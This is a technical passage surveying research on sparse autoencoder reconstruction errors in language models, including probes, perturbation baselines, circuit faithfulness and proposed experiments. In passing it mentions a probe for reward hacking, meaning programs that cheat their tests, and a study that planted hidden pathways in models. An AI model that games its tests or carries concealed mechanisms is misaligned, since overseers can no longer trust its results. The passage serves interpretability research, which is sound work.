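The formula assumes that the concept parts average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, and that the reconstruction splits into one piece per concept, with uncorrelated errors. Without these assumptions, the squared length would include cross terms between concepts. Real concepts overlap and occur together, so Zehavi and colleagues present the formula as an explanation of the incentive, not as a theorem about trained SAEs.

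The formula also omits the sparsity penalty, which treats rare and weak concepts differently. In a JumpReLU SAE with penalty λ per active latent, firing a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error on that token by more than λ. For a concept of strength s, perpendicular to the others, this requires s² > λ. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 0.5 is never worth a latent, however wide the dictionary, while a concept of strength 5 is worth one as soon as the dictionary has room, even if it occurs on one token in a million. Widening an SAE should therefore recover rare concepts, while weak ones may need a lower penalty and a higher L0. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' finding that the linearly predictable share of the error falls as either width or L0 rises.

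Zehavi and colleagues measured the energy gap in a small Qwen model, using a dataset of questions about fictitious authors. They found the three directions with the most variance in background texts, removed them from the activations on the target authors, and measured the three largest directions that remained. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy as these. This ratio exaggerates the disadvantage of a narrow concept, because removing the largest directions from any text's activations would remove most of their energy. In the larger Qwen model that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction had nearly all of the variance. However, Zehavi and colleagues report that the gap was far larger than for a random split of the same data, so the gap is probably not only an artefact.

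Changing the training objective gave more direct evidence. Zehavi and colleagues added a loss that rewards similar latents on different texts about the same author and different latents on background text. For each author, they took the five most selective latents and compared how strongly they activated on that author's texts with how strongly they activated on the background. The average ratio was 1.9 for an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the extra loss, and 24.5 when they also reserved part of the dictionary for the target authors. The activations evidently contained information that the ordinary SAE had not isolated, though that information could have been spread across the latents rather than left in ε.

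*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compares squared error with a loss based on what linear probes can read. In a simplified setting without sparsity, dropping a direction with variance v increases squared error in proportion to v. It increases the probe-based loss by (v / (v + r))², where r is the probe's penalty on large weights. Dropping a direction with variance 100 therefore increases squared error 100 times as much as dropping one with variance 1, but increases the probe-based loss only about 4 times as much when r = 1.

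The larger direction still comes first in both cases. To change the order, the researcher has to specify which concepts matter. The paper's synthetic experiment gave extra weight to a chosen group of low-amplitude concepts. This reduced the distortion of probe predictions for new combinations of those concepts by 25%, without measurably worsening reconstruction. The information an SAE loses therefore depends partly on what the researcher chooses to preserve within the same sparsity budget.

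### Dense and curved concepts

SAEs learn some dense structure, although the model of Engels and colleagues puts all of it in the error term. Many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens and could be artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this by removing the subspace that these latents span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations. They also tended to form pairs with opposite directions, which lets an SAE represent both signs of a quantity even though its latents cannot be negative.

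Some concepts vary along a curve or surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds for days, colours, temperatures and years in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along a manifold changed the model's output smoothly. An SAE can represent a manifold compactly, with a small group of latents that spans the space containing it. It can also tile the manifold, with different latents covering different regions.

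Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Whatever the design, reconstructing a manifold well generally took many more latents than the dimensions it occupies, and the latents partly duplicated one another. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. But the reconstruction preserved the geometry, so a curved concept can be hard to find among single latents without being lost to the error term.

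Tiling leaves a particular kind of error, as a toy case shows. Suppose hue is a point on a circle of radius 1, and eight latents point in evenly spaced directions. Each hue activates only the nearest latent, at the best possible strength. The reconstruction then misses about 5% of the circle's variance on average. A linear map from the activation x can predict only about 5% of this error, because the error changes sign each time the hue passes a latent's direction. The other 95% counts as nonlinear, even though the circle lies in a plane of the activation space.

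Suppose the label is "warm colour", and the warm colours are those nearest to four neighbouring latents. Linear probes on x and x̂ separate the classes perfectly. A linear probe on ε gives scores that are symmetric around zero in each class, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. A large nonlinear error can therefore come from a concept that a linear probe can still read perfectly from the SAE's reconstruction.

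### Distortion from the SAE itself

Delisle and Tan describe in detail one source of distortion involving PC1, the direction with most of the variance. A TopK SAE could reconstruct PC1 with one latent, but it usually combines several latents that each point partly along PC1 and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere have to cancel. If one of these latents is slightly too strong on some token, the reconstruction gains a component that is not in the activation, and ε contains the same component with the opposite sign.

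Each SAE had between 38 and 106 such latents, about 1% of its active dictionary. At most 2.6% of them recurred in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Training without PC1 cut the error outside PC1 by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. The reduction may also come from freeing latents to represent other features, so it does not measure the distortion alone. Because so few of these latents recur, changing the seed suggests a check. A concept the SAE misses because the concept is weak should stay in the error term when the seed changes, while a pattern created by a particular set of latents should disappear from it.

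### What each explanation predicts for a probe

The linear split allows the linearly predictable and nonlinear parts of the error to be probed separately on labelled datasets, but no published study appears to have done this.

The obvious version, training a new probe on each part, has a flaw. The linearly predictable error is Bx + b₀, and a square matrix fitted to real data is almost always invertible. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, a new probe on Bx can therefore match any probe on x. It would score highly even for a concept that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, by multiplying a tiny remnant by enormous weights. A fixed probe avoids the problem because its class difference splits exactly:

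Δ(x) = Δ(x̂) + Δ(linearly predictable error) + Δ(nonlinear error)

In the redundancy case, where the SAE scales a concept by 0.8, the three shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. In the small-direction case, where it drops the concept, they are 0%, 100% and 0%.

A new probe is more informative on the nonlinear error. This error is what remains after a least-squares fit, so it is uncorrelated with every linear function of x on the data used for the fit. If the label is close to a linear function of x, a linear probe should find little in the nonlinear error. In the toy XOR case, by contrast, the nonlinear error separates the classes perfectly, although the linearly predictable error is constant and a probe on x has an AUC of 0.5.

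The table gives the predictions that follow from the toy cases and the model of Engels and colleagues.

| What is in ε | New probe on x̂ | Linear share of a fixed probe's margin | New probe on nonlinear error | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Near chance | Large | Near chance | A second SAE learns a latent for it |
| Concept scaled down evenly | High | Small | Near chance | Rescaling the latent removes it |
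| Concept missed when weak | Fair to high | Varies | Above chance | Falls as L0 rises |
| Dense structure in its own subspace | Low | Large | Near chance | Persists as the SAE widens |
| Curved concept, tiled by latents | High | Small | Near chance | A nonlinear probe does better |
| Pattern introduced by the SAE | Varies | Small | Above chance | Changes with the SAE's seed |

A combination such as an XOR belongs in the first row if the model has a direction for it, and in the last row if it is readable only because of the SAE's errors. A probe on x can help distinguish the two cases, since it should succeed only in the first.

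The rows are harder to tell apart when concepts overlap heavily. In the random-direction calculation, the nonlinear error still contains a fraction 1 − p of each missing concept's strength, so a probe on that error could succeed even without any distortion. Retraining the SAE with a new seed would help distinguish them, because concepts that are missing for lack of energy should mostly stay missing.

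Fitting B by regression takes far more examples than the activation has dimensions, so a typical labelled dataset is too small. A researcher could fit B on general text, as Engels and colleagues did, and then apply it to the labelled examples. The nonlinear error may then correlate with x on those examples, especially if they come from an unusual domain. Measuring R² again on unlabelled text from the same domain would reveal this, and a large drop would be a reason to refit B on that text.

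For the reward-hacking probe, if a large share of the 74% were in the linear error and a new probe trained on x̂ performed poorly, that would be a good reason to train a second SAE on programs that cheat their tests. If most of the 74% were in the nonlinear error, it would make more sense to retrain the original SAE with a different seed or a higher L0 and see whether the share changed.

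## Testing whether the model uses what the error term carries

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly from the error term ε even if later layers don't use that information. Suppose the later layers depend on the activation x only through the score r · x, and the concept lies along a direction perpendicular to r. Changing the concept's strength then changes the probe's output but not the model's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) calls the set of changes that don't affect the model's output the "behavioral null-space".

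To find out whether the model uses ε, researchers have to change ε and observe the output. They can test whether the model needs ε by removing it and running the later layers on the reconstruction x̂ alone or on x̂ plus the average error term. To test whether differences in ε between prompts affect the answer, they can swap error terms, adding the error term from one prompt to the reconstruction from another that differs only in the concept.

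A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities p and the new ones q:

KL = Σ p log₂(p / q), summed over possible next tokens

If two words' probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. For a question with two possible answers, researchers often use the difference between the answers' logits instead.

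A model may use information even if removing one component that carries it has little effect. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), grammatical number became easier to decode from a GPT-2 model after layer 7, but removing individual circuits barely affected subject-verb agreement. Several circuits may compute number in parallel, so the model can still get agreement right when one is removed.

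### Gurnee's perturbation study and its baseline

In an early removal test, Gurnee (2024) compared reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The test used GPT-2 small, 2 million tokens of text and one SAE per layer. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

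Gurnee found that correcting the length of the reconstructions did not close the gap, so shrinkage was not the cause. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across the text. For some tokens, though, the reconstruction did no more harm than a typical random point, while for others it did far more.

The main objection was that the random points might affect the output less because their error is spread across all directions. A random error of length 1 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions has a typical component of 1/√768, or about 0.036, along any given direction. An error of the same length spread evenly over ten concept directions has a component of about 0.32 along each. If later layers filter out components below 0.1, only the second error changes the output. One commenter argued that an SAE with the right directions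 but slightly wrong strengths would make this second kind of error. Gurnee found the argument sensible but would have expected a more consistent gap in the data if it were right.

Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) repeated the comparison with better baselines. They moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Reconstructions still did much more harm than Gurnee's random points, but generally about as much as the new baselines. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably across other layers. Reconstruction errors therefore no longer look pathological, since they affect the model roughly as much as other changes of the same length that resemble differences between real activations. This result alone does not show whether the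 errors carry any particular concept.

The same experiments show that a large error can have little effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors, yet moving an activation along their error directions had little effect until the distance reached about 50, compared with an average of about 82 between two real activations at that layer. Their errors mostly lie in directions to which the later layers are insensitive.

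### Reconstruction quality and behaviour in later studies

The effect of an error also depends on what the later layers do with it. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activation with its reconstruction in Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time. The last column shows how often the altered model kept the original's top prediction.

| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction |
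|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% |

They then measured the divergence a few layers after each replacement. Replacements at early layers caused a moderate initial mismatch that grew rapidly through the model, while those at late layers caused a small one that hardly grew. In GPT-2 small, the mismatch did not depend as strongly on depth, so the pattern is not general.

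The early-layer figures are suspiciously bad. With the layer 4 reconstruction, the model's loss was 15.7 bits, close to the 17.0 bits of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied a TopK rule to every SAE, including any trained without one, and this mismatch may have caused some of the damage.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents, keeping the error term ε and everything else fixed, to test how well the sum of the latents' individual effects predicted their joint effect. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left a median of 2.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12.0% for rotated versions of the same directions. But across six matched SAEs, this measure and reconstruction quality gave different assessments, so a good result with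 ε in place does not establish good reconstruction. Because ε stayed in place throughout, as it did when Tiwari and colleagues removed latents, the results also provide little evidence about how the model would behave without it.

### Error terms as parts of a circuit

To study the role of ε in a specific task, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treated latents and error terms as nodes in a graph of the model's computation. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs (those of each layer's feed-forward network) and the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked each node by its indirect effect:

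indirect effect = m(original prompt, with the node's value from a second prompt) − m(original prompt)

Here m measures the model's preference for one verb form over the other, and the second prompt differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A circuit is the set of nodes whose effects exceed a threshold. To test it, they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value and calculated:

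faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than replacing everything with averages.

SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison favors the SAEs, because an error term counts as one node although it is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed all the residual stream error terms, performance dropped severely. Removing the MLP and attention error terms did less damage, and *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern. The residual stream's error term can contain contributions from every earlier layer, while an MLP's error term affects only what one layer adds.

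### Removing error terms and restoring latents

Kutsyk and colleagues (2025) followed up on this result in Gemma-2 2B using Gemma Scope SAEs. Their prompts placed a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls".

Averaging faithfulness over prompts is unreliable because the denominator is close to zero when the full model barely prefers the correct verb. For example, if m is 0.5 for the empty circuit, 0.7 for the full model and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 10. Keeping only prompts on which the full model's logit difference was above 4 left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts and lowered mean faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53 for one circuit of about 1,000 nodes. That circuit worked on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so even the filtered mean describes few individual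 prompts.

Kutsyk and colleagues then replaced the residual stream error terms at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Next, they left these averages in place but reset selected latents to their values from the normal run. They needed to reset about 25 latents per layer around layers 18 and 19 to bring faithfulness back to roughly 0.75–0.85, although they had expected that a single "plural subject" latent at layer 18 might be enough. Restoring latents only at layers 16 and 17 did little.

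This result narrows down where the damage matters but does not identify its cause. Resetting the latents gives the model the subject's number directly, so it should help whether the missing error terms had supplied that number or their absence disrupted a calculation that did not get the number from them.

Kutsyk and colleagues also removed error terms from a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this before layer 10 usually left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and removing the error terms from all of them lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Other components can partly compensate for removed ones, so the small effects of removing error terms from a few layers may understate what those terms normally do.

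Setting the error terms to zero in these windows did more damage than replacing them with their averages, while for latents the choice made little difference. The average is the same for singular and plural subjects, so it cannot carry the subject's number. It might carry information common to all these sentences, or act as an offset that later layers need to work normally. But in the restoration experiment, zeroing did less damage than averaging, and restoring the top 100 latents in layers 16 to 19 returned faithfulness to 1. Kutsyk and colleagues found this counterintuitive, and it makes any interpretation of the average's contribution uncertain.

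### A concept assembled across layers

Kutsyk and colleagues favour cross-layer superposition as the explanation, an idea from researchers at Anthropic. Several layers each write part of a concept's representation into the residual stream. At layer 14, the partial sum may not correspond to any property of the text, so the SAE has no latent for it and leaves it in ε. By layer 18, the sum is complete, and a "plural subject" latent can represent it. On this account, the error terms between these layers hold intermediate steps of a calculation.

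Alternatively, the error terms may contain ordinary concepts that the SAEs failed to learn. Kutsyk and colleagues find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same concepts in such a common task. They also point out that error terms in the circuit connect strongly to other error terms and much less to latents. But both observations are consistent with the SAEs missing a weak concept. The residual stream carries a direction forward until some layer changes it, and if the direction is too weak for the SAE to learn a latent for it at one layer, it is probably too weak at the next. The same concept would then appear in the error terms of successive layers.

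A third possibility is that the error terms hold leftovers of older mechanisms, which the model still uses alongside better ones it learned later. Kutsyk and colleagues doubt this because removing the error terms did so much harm. They planned to test their own explanation, cross-layer superposition, with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, but too many of the crosscoders' latents never activated. Cross-layer superposition therefore remains a hypothesis without direct evidence for this task.

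### Missing information or an unfamiliar input?

All three explanations assume that the model depends on information in ε, but a commenter on the post suggested that it might not. The model was never trained on reconstructions without ε, so its later layers may process x̂ badly. Adding ε back would then help because it turns x̂ into a normal activation, whatever concepts ε contains. The commenter would favour this explanation if only the nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map predicts from x, turned out to matter.

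There is good evidence that reconstructions are unusual inputs. Grant and colleagues compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with natural activations and found that the two distributions differed more than those of two natural samples did. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of latents. Real activations have a plateau around them where small changes hardly affect the output, but the artificial ones had none, even after the researchers matched several statistical properties of real latents.

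Adapting the model to the SAE tests more directly how much this matters. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a frozen Gemma Scope SAE into a Gemma 2 model and trained small changes to the weights of later layers to match the original model's predictions. These layers received only reconstructions, so they could not recover anything the reconstructions had lost. Yet training removed 30–55% of the next-token loss that inserting the SAE had added, and changing only the layer right after the SAE achieved 88% of that improvement. A substantial part of the added loss therefore seems to come from information that is still in x̂, but in a form the unadapted model cannot use well.

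The other 45–70% is not necessarily missing information, because the loss was still improving when training stopped. But some of the gain may come from ordinary fine-tuning, since the adapted models sometimes did slightly better on benchmarks even without the SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) used an even simpler correction, a low-rank linear map applied to x̂, which gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE itself. These are averages over general text, and the proportions could be quite different for subject-verb agreement.

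Kutsyk and colleagues replied to the commenter that swapping error terms between prompts raises the logit of the other verb form. An unfamiliar input might make the model worse at the task, but there is no obvious reason it would push the answer towards "plural" when ε comes from a plural prompt. The commenter agreed that this made the objection much weaker, though both effects could still be present.

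The reply is good evidence that ε contains information about grammatical number and that the model responds to it, but it does not show that the model lacks this information without ε. Suppose a coordinate of the activation is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, the SAE keeps 80% of it, and the later layers multiply it by 5 to get the logit difference. The following table gives the results for a plural prompt.

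| Input to the later layers | Coordinate | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ + ε | 1.0 | 5 |
| x̂ alone | 0.8 | 4 |
| x̂ + ε from a singular prompt | 0.6 | 3 |

Swapping ε moves the answer in the expected direction, although the model does nearly as well with no error term at all. Small losses like this can also add up. If nine successive SAEs each pass on 80% of the signal they receive, and no layer replenishes it, only 13% is left. Removing error terms from many layers at once could therefore do severe damage even if each reconstruction preserves the concept well. (Real losses can't be this uniform. After Kutsyk and colleagues restored latents at layers 18 and 19, faithfulness was around 0.8 with several later error terms still missing.)

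Chen and colleagues found that damage accumulated across SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting seven raised the loss to 7.83 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and adapting the model lowered it to 2.78. In that experiment they also adapted layers before the SAEs, so the model could learn to encode information in a form the SAEs would preserve.

Swapping has another weakness, because it can produce the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output depends on the sign of:

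y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so their effects on y cancel and only h₃ and h₄ matter. For example, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second to the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer flips because h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel, which makes it look as if h₂ controls the answer.

When an SAE adds something that is not in x, the reconstruction and error term cancel in this way, and a swap can stop them from cancelling. Delisle and Tan found a related effect among the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1, the direction with most of the variance. Removing one of these latents can do a lot of damage because their unwanted parts no longer cancel. In four models, removing only the part of an important latent outside PC1 accounted for 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole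 latent. Broken cancellation could explain Kutsyk and colleagues' result only if it consistently favoured the other verb form, which would require the SAE's mistakes to depend on the subject's number.

Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones does not solve this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on normal prompts, then tried to identify interventions that gave the right answer only through these pathways. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing. A better method restricted later neurons to the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when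 only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% for one type of intervention on subject-verb agreement. Liu and Chen did not swap error terms, but their method would apply to Kutsyk and colleagues' swaps with little change.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

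The commenter proposed splitting ε into its linearly predictable and nonlinear parts and restoring each separately. This would be informative, but the split does not cleanly separate missing concepts from the SAE's own mistakes. A sharper test would separate the number information in ε from the rest.

Let u be the unit vector along the difference between the average error terms for plural and singular subjects, estimated on separate prompts. The grammatical-number component of ε is then (u · ε)u. The table lists each explanation's predictions for the model's performance with different inputs.

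| Input to the later layers | If the model needs number information from ε | If x̂ is only unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| x̂ + ε from another prompt with the same number | Mostly recovers | Recovers if the mixture looks natural |
| x̂ + ε from a prompt with the other number | Shifts to the other verb | Same as the row above |
| x̂ + number part of ε | Mostly recovers | Barely recovers |
| x̂ + ε without its number part | Barely recovers | Mostly recovers |

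The last two rows are the most useful because removing one direction from ε leaves nearly all of ε intact. If number occupies several directions, u would have to be replaced with a small subspace, with random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. It would also be best to test one layer at a time at first, so that small losses cannot accumulate, and to repeat the test with SAEs trained from different seeds.

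A probe for number on x̂ would complete the experiment. If the probe does poorly and the number part of ε restores the right verb, the model was using information that the SAE had lost. If the probe is nearly perfect and the number part still helps, the SAE has probably kept the concept but made it too weak or moved it to a direction that the later layers do not use.
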